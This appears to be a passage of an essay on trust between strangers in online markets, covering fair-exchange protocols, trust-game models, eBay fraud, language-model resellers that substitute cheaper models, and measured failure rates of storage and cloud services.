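Computer scientists study this as the fair exchange problem. Two parties, usually Alice and Bob, each have an electronic item and a description of the item they want in return. Pagnia and colleagues ask three things of a fair exchange protocol:

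- If both follow it, both want the exchange and both items match their descriptions, each ends up with the other's item.
- Anyone who follows it eventually reaches an end, with either success or cancellation.
- If one of them breaks the rules or offers the wrong item, an honest partner neither wins nor loses anything valuable.

In 1980, Even and Yacobi argued that no protocol between two parties who distrust each other can meet all three demands without a third party that both trust. Rabin independently reached a similar conclusion about the exchange of secrets in 1981, and DeMillo, Lynch and Merritt formalised the arguments in 1982.

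As a sketch of the proof, suppose such a protocol exists, and number its messages in the order Alice and Bob send them. At the start neither can work out the other's item, and at the end both can. Let message *n* be the first that gives Alice enough information to work out Bob's item. Bob must have sent it, because Alice learns only from messages she receives. Let message *n*′ be the first that gives Bob enough to work out Alice's item, which Alice must have sent. The two messages have different senders, so they are different messages, and one comes first.

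Suppose message *n* gives Alice Bob's item and message *n*′ gives Bob hers. If *n*′ comes first, Bob can withhold *n* and leave Alice with nothing. If *n* comes first, Alice can do the same to Bob. Either way, one party can stop while holding both items, so the protocol is not fair.

The proof assumes that no trusted third party takes part and that either party may stop at any point. Even, Goldreich and Lempel (1985), in *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts*, add that the original result concerns all-or-nothing transmission. A single message must take the receiver from being unable to work out any bit of what he wants to being able to work out all of it.

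Torabi Dashti and Mauw stress that the result holds even when every message arrives within a known time, so better connections would not help. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) also assumed timely messages and proved that fair exchange is impossible unless the parties can identify a participant they all trust from the start.

Pagnia and Gärtner gave a different proof in 1999, for networks with no limit on how long a message may take. They showed that two machines could use a fair exchange protocol to agree on a common decision. Earlier researchers had proved that such agreement is impossible on these networks if even one machine may crash, because the others cannot tell a crashed machine from a slow one. The proof holds even if nobody cheats. Torabi Dashti and Mauw regard the two results as separate difficulties, neither of which directly implies the other.

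In the preprint *Two Party Fair Exchange*, Dalton, Thomas and Cheung (2023) dispute the need for a third party, which they describe as a widely held belief. But Even and Yacobi's argument covers every possible sequence of messages, so a protocol that avoids its conclusion has to give up one of its assumptions or accept a different notion of fairness.

A trusted third party offers a simple solution. Alice and Bob both send their items to a trustee, who checks them and passes them on only if both are right. Optimistic protocols call on the trustee only when something goes wrong. He must then be able to repair the damage, either by producing the missing item himself or by cancelling the one already delivered. Pagnia and colleagues advise that the owner of an item that the trustee can cancel should send it first.

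According to that advice, the buyer of storage can safely pay first if a trustee can reverse her payment. But the trustee cannot collect a month of storage from the seller in advance or supply it afterwards. He can only return the buyer's money, and he must first find out whether the seller kept the file.

### Paying in instalments

The proof does not rule out gradual exchanges. In the contract-signing protocol of Even, Goldreich and Lempel, Alice and Bob take turns revealing the secrets that make up their signatures, one bit at a time. Beforehand, each receives one secret from every pair that the other holds, without the sender knowing which one. This lets the receiver catch false bits with high probability.

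If Bob stops just after receiving a bit, Alice is one bit behind him and has to search through twice as many possibilities. When he has 19 bits left to guess, he faces about 524,000 possibilities and she faces about 1,049,000. Her search takes longer, but neither has a decisive lead. Even and colleagues claim only approximate fairness and assume both sides have roughly equal computing power. If Bob's computer were a thousand times faster than Alice's, he could stop when the search was already easy for him but still very slow for her.

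The equivalent for goods and money is to trade in small portions. In *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*, Sandholm and Lesser (1995) looked for ways to divide a trade so that, at every step, both sides gain more by continuing than by vanishing with what they have. Sandholm later built a planner for such trades into eMediator, an electronic commerce server.

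To meet this requirement, the remaining payments must at least cover the seller's remaining costs, or he will leave. They must also not exceed the value of what the buyer has yet to receive, or she will leave.

The buyer and seller could split the 7-euro month of storage into four weekly purchases. Each week the buyer pays 1.75 euros in advance for storage that is worth 2.50 euros to her and costs the seller 1 euro. She also checks weekly that the seller still has the file by requesting a randomly chosen piece, and stops paying if the file is gone. A seller who vanishes after the first payment then takes 1.75 euros instead of 7.

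The last week is still unprotected. Once the buyer has made her fourth payment, the seller expects no more money and can save 1 euro by deleting the file. If she pays at the end of each week instead, she can take the fourth week's storage and keep her last 1.75 euros. One of the two conditions has to fail at the end, unless the last portion costs the seller nothing to deliver. That can happen when someone sells copies of songs, because withholding the last song saves almost nothing, but storage uses disk space and electricity until the final hour.

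If both parties are purely selfish and can work this out, the unprotected last week also undermines the earlier ones. The buyer foresees that the seller will delete the file in week four, so she will not pay for that week. The seller then has nothing to lose by deleting it in week three, so the buyer will not pay for that week either. The same reasoning applies back to the first week, so the exchange never starts.

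This conclusion depends on both sides knowing which week is the last. Suppose instead that the arrangement has no fixed end, and that after each week there is a chance *d* that the buyer wants another. If the seller stays honest, he can expect *d*/(1 − *d*) further weeks, each bringing a profit of 0.75 euros. If *d* is above about 57 percent, that is worth more than the 1 euro he would save by deleting the file now. Sandholm and Lesser also analysed trades in which agents' present conduct affects their future contracts.

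Very small portions help too. If the buyer pays by the hour, she has about 1 cent at risk at a time, and a seller may not think it worth altering his program to steal a cent. This seems to be the best practical argument for instalments, even though it does not make the trade strictly safe. One drawback is having to make and check 720 payments a month. Instalments also suit some goods better than others, since half of an encrypted archive may be worthless, while half of a photograph collection is still worth having. According to Sandholm and Lesser, no fast method can reliably find a safe way to divide the trade when the value of one portion depends on the others.

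### Swaps on a ledger

Owners of digital currencies can exchange them with strangers through what programmers call an atomic swap. It uses a hash, a short fingerprint that is easy to calculate from a secret number but gives no practical way of working back to it. Suppose that Alice has bitcoin, the currency of another blockchain, and wants Bob's ether:

1. Alice chooses a secret number and locks her bitcoin under its hash. Bob can take the bitcoin by presenting the secret within 48 hours, after which it goes back to her.
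2. Bob locks his ether under the same hash. Alice can take the ether by presenting the secret within 24 hours, after which it goes back to him.
3. Alice presents the secret and takes the ether. This makes the secret public.
4. Bob copies the secret and takes the bitcoin.

If either of them gives up before the third step, both get their own money back. Bob's deadline is later than Alice's, so he has a day to act even if she waits until the last moment, though he has to be online during that day. Alice still has an advantage despite the locks, because she can watch the exchange rate for 24 hours and let the swap lapse if ether becomes cheaper.

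The swap is consistent with Even and Yacobi's result because the two ledgers together act as the trustee. They hold both items, check the secret and apply the deadlines. Alice and Bob do not have to trust each other, but both must trust the ledgers to keep following their rules.

A ledger can do this for bitcoin and ether because it records who owns them, so changing the record is the delivery. This is harder for other goods. A seller of a digital film could send it in encrypted form and let the buyer lock her payment under the hash of the key. He has to reveal the key to collect the money, and she can then open the file. But the ledger checks only that the key matches the hash, so the file may contain a different film. Pagnia and colleagues observed that this difficulty applies to encrypted items in general, because the parties again have to check that they are getting the right thing when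 they exchange the keys.

With storage, the ledger can verify even less. The buyer might hide a random number among her photographs, lock 7 euros under its hash and let the seller claim the money by presenting the number at the end of the month. He could copy the number on the first day, delete everything else and still collect. If the ledger's rules required him to present a different, randomly chosen piece of the file every day, he would have to keep the whole file. But when the buyer asked for it back, the photographs would travel directly from his machine to hers, and the ledger would have no record of whether he had sent them.

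## Strategic uncertainty about whether the partner will comply

In the trust game so far, the buyer never pays, because she is certain the seller will cheat. Real buyers often pay strangers in advance, and many of those strangers deliver. Balke and Eymann allow for this by giving some sellers a reason of their own to keep an agreement.

### Sellers who would rather not cheat

Balke and Eymann write *m* for the seller's inner cost of cheating, such as guilt, on the same scale as his payoffs in money. A seller who cheats still pockets *r*, but it is worth only *r* − *m* to him. Honest trade pays 1, so he keeps the agreement when

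*m* > *r* − 1.

With *r* at 1.5, *m* has to be above 0.5. In the euro version of the game, a month of storage sells for 6 euros and costs the seller 2. The seller delivers if avoiding the discomfort of cheating is worth more to him than the 2 euros he would save. The price doesn't affect his decision, since he has the buyer's money either way.

A seller who meets the condition is a trustworthy type. The label depends on the temptation as well as the person. Someone who would feel 3 euros' worth of guilt is trustworthy when storage costs him 2 euros a month and untrustworthy when it costs 4.

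The buyer cannot see *m*, but suppose she knows the share *p* of sellers who are trustworthy. Paying brings her 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so it is worth *p* on average. Not paying leaves her with *s*. She should therefore trade when

*p* > *s*.

With *s* at 0.4, the buyer pays only if more than 40 percent of sellers are trustworthy. If half of them are, her 6 euros buy storage worth 7.50 euros on average, but if only 30 percent are, she would get just 4.50 euros' worth and keeps her money. Since *s* is the price divided by what the storage is worth to her, a buyer with less to gain needs a larger share of sellers to be trustworthy. At 7 euros for storage worth 10, she needs more than 70 percent. Failures outside the seller's control raise the threshold further, because even a trustworthy seller then sometimes fails to deliver.

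When *p* is 30 percent, the trustworthy sellers lose their sales along with the cheats. They might lower their price to 4 euros, which would reduce *s* to about 0.27 and make the buyer willing to trade again. But a seller who never intends to store anything has no costs to cover, so he can match or beat any price an honest seller can afford. A study of counterfeit sellers on Amazon, published on the LSE blog (LSE, 2020), similarly predicted that where sellers can pass off fakes as genuine, dishonest ones would undercut on price and dominate the market.

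### Hidden types and hidden actions

Economists distinguish two problems that a buyer has with a seller she cannot observe. Adverse selection arises when the seller knows something about himself before the deal that the buyer doesn't (a hidden type). Moral hazard arises when he does something after the deal that she can't see (a hidden action).

In a storage market, adverse selection could begin with cautious buyers. If they have heard about deleted files and refuse to pay more than 3 euros, an honest seller with costs of 4 euros leaves the market. A cheat who stores nothing stays, because he still profits at that price. The buyers' caution thus lowers the average quality of the remaining sellers.

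Moral hazard can arise even with a seller who meant to deliver. Deleting the buyer's file would save him 2 euros, but he would feel 3 euros' worth of guilt, so he keeps it. In the second week, another customer offers him 4 euros for the same disk space, which outweighs the guilt, and he deletes the file. Checking his record before paying would not have helped the buyer, because he was honest when she chose him. She would have needed to monitor the file during the month or hold back part of the payment.

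In an open system she faces both problems, because anyone may join and each owner controls his own machine.

The trust game with types captures adverse selection better than moral hazard. The values of *m* and *r* determine what the seller will do, and the game can represent a tempting offer in the second week only as a change in *r* after the buyer has paid.

### How cheats crowd out honest sellers

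The share of trustworthy sellers may also change over time. Güth and Kliemt study this with what they call an indirect evolutionary approach. A seller's behavior depends on his motives, including guilt that can stop him from deleting a file, but whether sellers like him become more or less common depends only on how much money they make.

They compare this with the economist Armen Alchian's 1950 argument that competition keeps profitable firms in business whatever their managers' aims. A firm of engineers who care only about quality can outlast its rivals if quality happens to be profitable. A conscience could survive in the same way if having one happened to be advantageous.

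In a large anonymous market, it does not. Güth and Kliemt assume that buyers and sellers meet at random, that nobody can recognise a type, and that the type with higher earnings becomes more common. They set the gain from cheating at 1 and write *r* for the smaller gain from honesty. Dividing every payoff by *r* converts them to the scale used here, so their *r* of two thirds becomes an honest gain of 1 and a cheating gain of 1.5. The same conversion turns their condition for a trustworthy type, *m* > 1 − *r*, into Balke and Eymann's.

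As long as buyers keep paying, each cheat earns 1.5 and each trustworthy seller earns 1. If each type's share in the next round is proportional to its current share multiplied by its earnings, a market that starts with 80 percent trustworthy sellers has 73 percent after one round, then 64, 54, 44 and 35. At 35 percent, *p* is below *s* and buyers stop paying. A different growth rule would change the number of rounds, but the trustworthy share would fall under any rule that rewards higher earnings.

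Once trade has stopped, honest sellers and cheats both earn nothing, so their shares of the population could stay where they are. Güth and Kliemt add that buyers occasionally pay when they should not, and a cheat earns more from such a mistake than an honest seller would. The share of honest sellers therefore keeps falling, though much more slowly, until none are left.

Balke and Eymann apply the result to markets for computing power and storage. They expect customers in these markets to deal with any one supplier too rarely and too anonymously to learn that supplier's *m*.

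### When checking a seller is worth the cost

The outcome changes if the buyer can pay to test the seller before she decides, perhaps by hiring a service to look into his past. Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000), in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, worked out when such a test is worth buying. In their model, traders pay for the ability to test regardless of whether they end up buying or selling. Here only the buyer pays, once per purchase, and *t* is the cost of the test on her payoff scale.

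If the test is always right, she pays trustworthy sellers and keeps her money from the others. On average she ends up with *p* + (1 − *p*)*s* − *t*. What this gains her depends on what she would have done without the test:

- If *p* is below *s*, she would not have traded. The test finds her sellers worth paying, and it is worth buying if *p* > *t*/(1 − *s*).
- If *p* is above *s*, she would have paid everyone. The test saves her from the cheats, and it is worth buying if *p* < 1 − *t*/*s*.

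If *t* is 0.06, the test costs 90 cents on storage worth 15 euros, and it pays for itself when between 10 and 85 percent of sellers are trustworthy. If 95 percent are, the test saves the buyer 6 euros in one case out of 20, an average of 30 cents. If only 5 percent are, it finds her a good seller one time in 20. Trading with him gains her 9 euros, so the test is worth 45 cents on average, and she does better to stay out of the market.

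A less reliable test is worth buying over a narrower range. The table uses Güth and colleagues' formulas and assumes the test is equally reliable for both types of seller.

| How often the test is right | Share of trustworthy sellers at which a 90-cent test is worth buying | Highest cost at which anyone would buy the test |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 10 to 85 percent | 3.60 euros |
| 90 percent | 17 to 71 percent | 2.88 euros |
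| 75 percent | 29 to 53 percent | 1.80 euros |
| 60 percent | None | 0.72 euros |

Güth and Kliemt trace how this changes the share of sellers who are trustworthy. With the perfect 90-cent test, cheats lose their customers as long as that share is between 10 and 85 percent, so it rises to 85 percent. Above that point, buyers trust everyone without testing, so cheats prosper and the share falls back to 85 percent. If the share starts below 10 percent, nobody tests or trades, and the honest sellers slowly disappear. Some cheats therefore always survive unless the test is free and perfect, and honest sellers survive only if there are enough of them at the start.

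That result assumes that buyers decide each time whether to test. In the 2000 paper, testing is instead a habit that becomes more or less common depending on whether it pays, and the numbers of cheats and testing buyers rise and fall in a cycle. With the payoffs used here, cheating stops paying once more than a third of buyers test, because a gain of 1.5 from the other two thirds averages only 1 across all buyers. As cheats become rarer, testing becomes a waste of money, so fewer buyers test and the cheats return. A market could therefore look honest in one period and much worse in a later one without any change in its rules.

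The cost of a test may depend on how many cheats there are. Güth, Kliemt and Napel (2006), in *Population-Dependent Costs of Detecting Trustworthiness*, suggest that people talk about whichever type is rare, which makes it cheaper or easier to detect. If so, gossip could help in a mostly honest market, where a test with a fixed price is not worth buying.

### How realistic the evolutionary argument is

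Random matching is the easiest assumption to question, because buyers choose their sellers. Güth, Kliemt and Peleg acknowledge that people who can choose their partners can shut out the untrustworthy. A buyer who got her photographs back last month will probably return to the same seller. But choosing helps only if she chooses by a trait that honest sellers have and cheats lack. If she always takes the lowest price, she may meet cheats more often than she would if matched at random.

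As the weekly instalments showed, a seller who expects his customers to come back has a reason to be honest even without a conscience. A good reputation can give him a similar reason. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) had an established dealer sell matched lots of old postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1 percent more when he used his usual name. On a 6-euro month of storage, that premium would be about 50 cents, so a seller would have to earn it on more than four later sales to outweigh the 2 euros he saves by cheating once.

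The assumption that material success drives growth is more plausible for software than for people. People learn honesty from their families and colleagues, and they don't usually give it up because a competitor earns more. Someone renting out spare disk space can also stay honest for years without making much profit. But the owner of a program that cheats successfully can run it under a hundred names the same evening, and others can copy it. New members also affect how common cheating is, since a growing market keeps taking in people who learned their habits elsewhere. The model leaves out newcomers and has no time scale, so it does not predict whether a decline would take months or decades.

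### Trading cards on eBay

Measuring *p* in a real market is difficult because a buyer often cannot judge what she has received. Jin and Kato (2005), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, addressed this problem by buying baseball cards in eBay auctions and sending them to experts. The value of these cards depends heavily on their condition. In July 2001, a price guide listed one Ken Griffey Jr. card at 60 dollars in grade 8 out of 10 and at 1,200 dollars in grade 10. Many flaws are too small to see in a scanned picture.

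A professional grader will examine a card and seal it in plastic with its grade for 6 to 20 dollars. This is a costly test like the one in the model, except that it tests the card rather than the seller. According to Jin and Kato, grading leads to adverse selection among ungraded cards. Owners of the best cards have them graded and sell them online, mediocre cards stay in shops where customers can examine them, and the worst go online ungraded.

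Jin and Kato first tracked 1,124 eBay auctions of five kinds of card between April and December 2001. About a third were for ungraded cards, where buyers had little information beyond the seller's description. After adjusting for other differences between the auctions, buyers paid 51 percent more when the seller claimed a perfect 10, and 33 percent more when the seller claimed a 9, than when the seller claimed less than a 9.

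The two researchers then bought ungraded cards themselves, from December 2001 to March 2002. Each week they ranked the auctions by the card quality each seller claimed, and bid on one card from the top of the ranking and one from the middle. They paid for 107 cards. Four never arrived and seven were counterfeit, so they counted about one purchase in ten as fraudulent. Nine of the 11 frauds came from the sellers at the top of the ranking. The genuine cards from the two groups had nearly the same average grade, 7.30 for the top and 7.37 for the middle.

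Jin and Kato deliberately drew half of their sample from the boldest sellers, so one in ten is too high for the market as a whole. They estimate the risk across all online sales of these cards at roughly 3 percent, assuming no fraud on graded cards. A few of the counterfeits may also have come from sellers who had been fooled. Even a risk of one in ten would leave *p* far above 0.4, so it is no surprise that people kept buying.

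The buyers' behaviour fits the model less well. In the model the buyer knows how likely the seller is to cheat, but on eBay buyers paid the highest prices to the group most likely to defraud them. Jin and Kato think the most likely explanation is that some buyers were naive. If so, trade can continue even when *p* is below *s*, and the buyers who keep trading lose money on average.

One of the sellers who never delivered also shows how hard it can be to detect an agent's type. He completed seven sales honestly, then waited more than three weeks until eBay had deleted the details of what he had sold. Of his next 27 auctions, all within a week, 25 ended in fraud. He then abandoned the account and could have started again under a new name.

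### Güth and Kliemt's forecast for eBay

Güth and Kliemt applied their theory to eBay in 2004. They thought its founders had been lucky to start with enough honest traders. Because people traded on it rather carelessly, they inferred that most believed the share of trustworthy traders was too high for testing to be worthwhile. That share would therefore tend to fall and fraud would tend to increase. They were not sure eBay would survive, and expected it would have to become more "knave proof". They also asked whether such platforms would need stricter rules about who could join.

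eBay is still in business more than twenty years later, but it did not leave its rules alone. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) describe how in 2008 it made it less costly for buyers to share bad experiences. Other platforms have become stricter about admission. An OECD report on the trade in fakes describes checks on sellers before platforms let them trade, and Amazon says that it screens sellers when they register and verifies them again later. This is far from universal, since WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, found a coherent approach to counterfeits at only eight of the 50 marketplaces it studied.

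The forecast that eBay would have to change has therefore been more accurate than the forecast of decline. This supports the theory only modestly, because nobody knows how much fraud there would have been if eBay had kept its old rules. Complaint figures do not show this either. Jin and Kato report that losses from internet auction fraud rose from 17 million dollars in 2002 to 54 million in 2003, but the number of people trading online was also growing.

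### Resold access to language models

The newer market for access to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, resembles the sale of storage more closely than the market for trading cards does. The models run on machines that the customer never sees. Companies such as OpenAI charge for access by the amount of text processed. Some customers buy this access from a reseller, or relay, which forwards each request and returns the answer. They pay for a particular model but cannot see which one produced the answer. A relay that secretly uses a cheaper model saves money, much as a storage seller does by deleting a file.

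Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in use in 187 academic papers, and tested three of them on eight models each. They compared each service's answers with the typical answers of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers did not match the advertised model. When the researchers knew which model was running, the method wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest sellers and missed 5 percent of substitutions, so errors at those rates could not explain 11 mismatches. Higher prices did not protect buyers. One service charged the official price for OpenAI's GPT-5, but its answers resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small model that costs far less to run.

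A service can provide the right model and still give worse results. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash passed the identity test at all three services, yet it answered only about 37 percent of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 84 percent when Zhang and colleagues bought it from Google. They suspect that the services had reduced the computing the model could use for reasoning. If so, the services took a hidden action that an identity test could not detect.

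In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sold OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. They asked factual questions that the official model answers correctly and cheaper models tend to get wrong. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. A low price looks like a warning sign in this sample, though with so few relays the gap might be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues did not find this pattern in their sample.

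Wu and colleagues also repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Seven had switched between suspicious and unsuspicious, so a buyer cannot rely on a test result for long. Five relays reported processing between 4,200 and 60,000 more tokens (the pieces of text that providers count for billing) than the official service did for identical requests. The researchers could confirm at one of these relays that the extra tokens appeared on the bill.

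Neither team claims to have shown that a seller meant to cheat. A relay may add its own instructions to each request or reuse stored answers, and it may have told customers that it sometimes switches models. The results, which come from non-random samples, therefore measure how often customers got something different from the official service. The share of deliberate cheats could be lower.

Measurements of more serious offences give much lower figures. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 similar services in which nine inserted malicious commands into the answers and 18 misused their customers' login credentials. This may be because people's reluctance to cheat depends on the kind of cheating. Someone who would never steal a password might readily pass off a cheaper model as a better one, so a single figure for *p* can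 hide large differences between kinds of cheating.

Many of the customers who most need these tests would find them hard to run. Both teams compared the relays' answers with official ones, which requires an account with the official provider. Many customers use a relay because that provider does not serve their country or charges more than they can afford.

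## Parametric uncertainty from failures that nobody chose

An honest seller can still fail to deliver the file. A storm may cut off his power, or the network may be down on the day the buyer needs her photographs. Balke and Eymann add such events to the trust game as a single probability, *W*, that something outside both parties' control stops the exchange after the buyer has paid.

### The buyer's rule with failures

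When a failure occurs in the model, the buyer loses her payment, and the seller earns nothing and has no decision to make. It is a little odd that a storage seller earns nothing, since he already has the 6 euros, but this does not affect his choice. If nothing fails, he faces the same decision as before, so a higher *W* does not make anyone less honest.

The buyer gets her file back only if nothing fails, which has probability 1 − *W*, and the seller is trustworthy, which has probability *p*. If failures strike honest and dishonest sellers equally often, paying is worth *p*(1 − *W*) to her on average. Not paying leaves her with *s*, so she should trade when

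*p*(1 − *W*) > *s*, or equivalently *p* > *s*/(1 − *W*).

The table keeps *s* at 0.4, which is a price of 6 euros for storage worth 15.

| Probability of failure, *W* | Share of trustworthy sellers the buyer needs | Average value of paying if half the sellers are trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 7.50 euros |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 6.75 euros |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 5.25 euros |

If half the sellers are trustworthy, the buyer pays in the first two cases and keeps her 6 euros in the third, although no seller has become less honest. Her decision changes at a failure rate of 20 percent. At 60 percent or more, she would not pay even if every seller were trustworthy.

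Failures also make a market end sooner when cheats are spreading. They reduce the earnings of honest sellers and cheats in the same proportion, so the trustworthy share falls at the same speed as in Güth and Kliemt's argument. In the earlier example, buyers stopped paying after five rounds. With *W* at 0.3, they stop after three, when 54 percent of sellers are still trustworthy.

### Measured failure rates

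The size of *W* depends on what the buyer has bought and for how long. For storage, disk failure is the obvious starting point. Backblaze (2026), a company that sells online storage, recorded an annualized failure rate of 1.24 percent among 341,263 hard drives in the first quarter of 2026. Its rate for all of 2025 was 1.36 percent, or about 0.1 percent a month. At that rate, the share of trustworthy sellers the buyer needs stays very close to 40 percent.

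A stranger's disk is probably less reliable than one of Backblaze's. Backblaze tests drives before using them, and when it suspected a fault in one group of drives, it stopped sending new data to the systems that contained them. Even so, the lifetime failure rates of the models it lists range from 0.42 to 5.78 percent a year. Its software also keeps most drive failures from destroying data, whereas a seller with one disk and no copies loses everything when the disk fails.

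Whole data centres fail too. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports a survey in which half of 754 operators had an outage with some impact in the previous three years, down from 74 percent in 2020. If the risk were constant, an operator's chance of such an outage would be about 1.9 percent a month. Operators rated nearly three quarters of these outages as negligible or minimal. An outage usually delays the return of a file without destroying it, so it harms a buyer of storage only if she needs the file that day. It would matter more to someone who had rented computing power to meet a deadline.

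Machines in open networks can be much less dependable. *How Bitcoin Forms Its Network* (2026) puts daily churn, the rate at which machines join and leave, at about 5 percent for both Bitcoin and Dogecoin, a smaller cryptocurrency. If a storage seller had a 5 percent chance of leaving each day and never came back, he would have only a 21 percent chance of still being there after 30 days. *W* would be 0.79, and no buyer in the example would pay.

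That calculation is too pessimistic. Most absences in the data last a single day and probably reflect measurement errors or brief interruptions, and the owners of these machines never promised anyone a month of service. Some departures are also not outside failures, because the owners chose to switch their machines off. The failure rate of a paid seller on a home machine probably lies in the very wide range between the disk figure and this one.

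### When many sellers fail together

A buyer who doubts one seller's equipment can store a second copy with another. If two honest sellers each fail in 10 percent of months, and they fail independently, she loses both copies in only 1 percent of months. But if both rent disk space from the same hosting company, and its outages account for 8 of those 10 percentage points, the second copy only reduces her risk of losing the data in a given month from 10 percent to just over 8 percent.

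Balke and Eymann's model leaves this out because it looks at one exchange at a time and treats each failure as independent. The omission doesn't change a buyer's average payoff from a single purchase, which depends only on how often her seller fails. It matters when she relies on several sellers, or when someone wants to know how many buyers will lose their files in the same week.

A large failure of this kind began on 19 October 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to a mistake in the timing of two programs. DynamoDB is a database that many customers and many of AWS's own services depend on. To reach it, a program looks up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. AWS updates the directory entry automatically. One program writes plans that list the machines that should receive traffic, and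 three others carry out the plans, running independently in case one fails.

That night one of the three programs fell far behind. While it was still working through an old plan, another finished installing the newest plan and started deleting outdated ones. The slow program then overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked at the start that its plan was the latest, but by then that check was out of date. The other program's clean-up deleted the old plan, which left the entry for DynamoDB in northern Virginia with no addresses. The automatic system could not repair this, so engineers had to.

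They restored the entry in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14. The system that manages AWS's physical servers needed DynamoDB, so customers could not start new rented machines. When the database came back, that system had so much work waiting that it could not catch up until engineers restarted parts of it. Some callers to companies that ran their call centres on AWS heard busy tones, and customers could not file support requests. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the outage also stopped Signal, a messaging service run by a separate organisation, for hours.

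Machines already running in Virginia stayed up, and customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use them. But for about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, another AWS database, could not log in with certain accounts anywhere in the world, because the software looked up those accounts in Virginia. A buyer who had chosen two sellers on different continents could not have known about a link like that.

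Open networks may run on less varied infrastructure than their lists of members suggest. *Multiple Sides of 36 Coins* (2025) reports that on a typical day, hosting companies housed 41 percent of the active machines in Filecoin, a network on which people sell storage, 53 percent in Bitcoin and 96 percent of the Solana machines in the data. These figures combine all hosting companies, so an outage at one of them would affect fewer machines. They still show that machines with different owners may depend on the same building or power supply.

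### Failures that a seller makes more likely

In the model, *W* is independent of both players. In practice, the seller decides how old his disk is, whether he keeps a spare and whether he tests it. A power cut is outside his control, but whether it destroys the file may depend on whether he bought a backup battery.

Suppose the seller with one disk loses the file in 10 percent of months, and a second disk in another building would cut this to 2 percent for 50 cents a month. The file is worth 15 euros to the buyer, so her average monthly loss would fall from 1.50 euros to 30 cents. The second disk would therefore save her 1.20 euros a month and leave the two of them 70 cents better off in total.

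The seller gets none of the 1.20 euros, because he keeps her 6 euros whether or not the file survives. His monthly profit is 4 euros with one disk and 3.50 with two, so he buys one. Even if a failed exchange earned him nothing, as Balke and Eymann assume, he would average 3.60 euros with one disk and 3.43 with two.

The buyer would pay him another 50 cents for the second disk. But he could take the money and not buy the disk, and in 90 months out of 100 she would get her file back anyway. This is moral hazard, because she can't see whether he bought it. Not buying the disk also takes less dishonesty than deleting a file. A seller who would feel 3 euros' worth of guilt about a deletion may feel none about putting off a purchase.

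Low spending can still be reasonable. If the second disk cost 1.50 euros a month, it would cost more than it saved, and both sides would do better with one disk and a lower price. Backblaze similarly argues that aiming for no failures among its own drives would be imprudent when its software already prevents most data loss.

The parties' agreement seems the best basis for separating strategic from parametric uncertainty. A seller who promised two copies and kept one has broken the agreement, even if his only disk failed by chance, so that risk is strategic. If he promised only to store the file with ordinary care, a somewhat higher failure rate is part of what the buyer bought, though she may not have realised it. Many agreements don't cover copies or maintenance, so much carelessness is hard to classify.

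Surveys of data centres suggest that such mixed cases are common. Donnellan and colleagues report that 92 percent of respondents said human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages. When asked how, 59 percent mentioned staff who did not follow procedures. Some of the largest new sites for training AI models are also relatively fragile by design, since their owners built them quickly and modelled them on cryptocurrency mines. An outage at one of these sites might start with the power grid and still result partly from a decision about cost.

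If buyers cannot see which sellers use only one disk, those sellers earn more and, by Güth and Kliemt's reasoning, become more common. In the example, the average failure rate would drift from 2 percent towards 10, and the share of trustworthy sellers the buyer needs would rise from 41 percent to 44. That increase is small, but it comes from sellers classed as honest in the model.

### Whether people treat the two risks alike

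A buyer who cares only about money should not mind whether she loses her file through cheating or bad luck, though real people may. If half the sellers are trustworthy and the failure rate is 10 percent, she gets her file back 45 percent of the time, the same as with 45 percent trustworthy sellers and no failures.

*Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) tested this with 145 students in the Boston area. Each decision maker could take 10 dollars for certain or accept a gamble that paid either 15 or 8. In one version, a marble drawn from a bowl determined the payoff. In another, a second student determined it by choosing between 15 dollars each and a split of 22 for herself and 8 for the decision maker. A third version used marbles again but paid a passive second student the same amounts as in the second version, to check whether people simply cared about what somebody else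 earned.

Without revealing the odds, Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each decision maker for the lowest chance of winning 15 dollars at which he or she would accept the gamble. If the true chance was at least that high, the gamble went ahead, and otherwise the decision maker received the 10 dollars. In principle, this makes it best to answer truthfully. Nine of the 31 students in the second mover's role chose the even split, so the chance in the marble versions was set at 29 percent as well. Someone who cared only about average winnings would have required a chance of at least 28.6 percent.

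| What settled the gamble | Decision makers | Average lowest acceptable chance | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marble, with no second person | 25 | 37 percent | 30 percent |
| A marble, with a passive second person | 29 | 32 percent | 29 percent |
| The second person's choice | 31 | 54 percent | 50 percent |

The difference between the last two rows was statistically significant, but the difference between the first two was not. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concluded that betrayal harms people beyond the money they lose, and they called this extra harm a betrayal cost. As a rough guide to its size, a person who otherwise cared only about average winnings would ask for 54 percent if being betrayed felt like losing another $3.90.

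If being cheated hurts the buyer as much as losing another 3 euros, she needs more than 50 percent of the sellers to be trustworthy before she pays, rather than 40 percent, even if nothing ever fails. Improving the sellers' honesty would then help trade more than an equal improvement in their equipment.

*Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) repeated the comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and people again generally asked for better odds from a person than from a lottery. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* reported a gap of 10 to 20 percent in Brazil, Switzerland and the United States.

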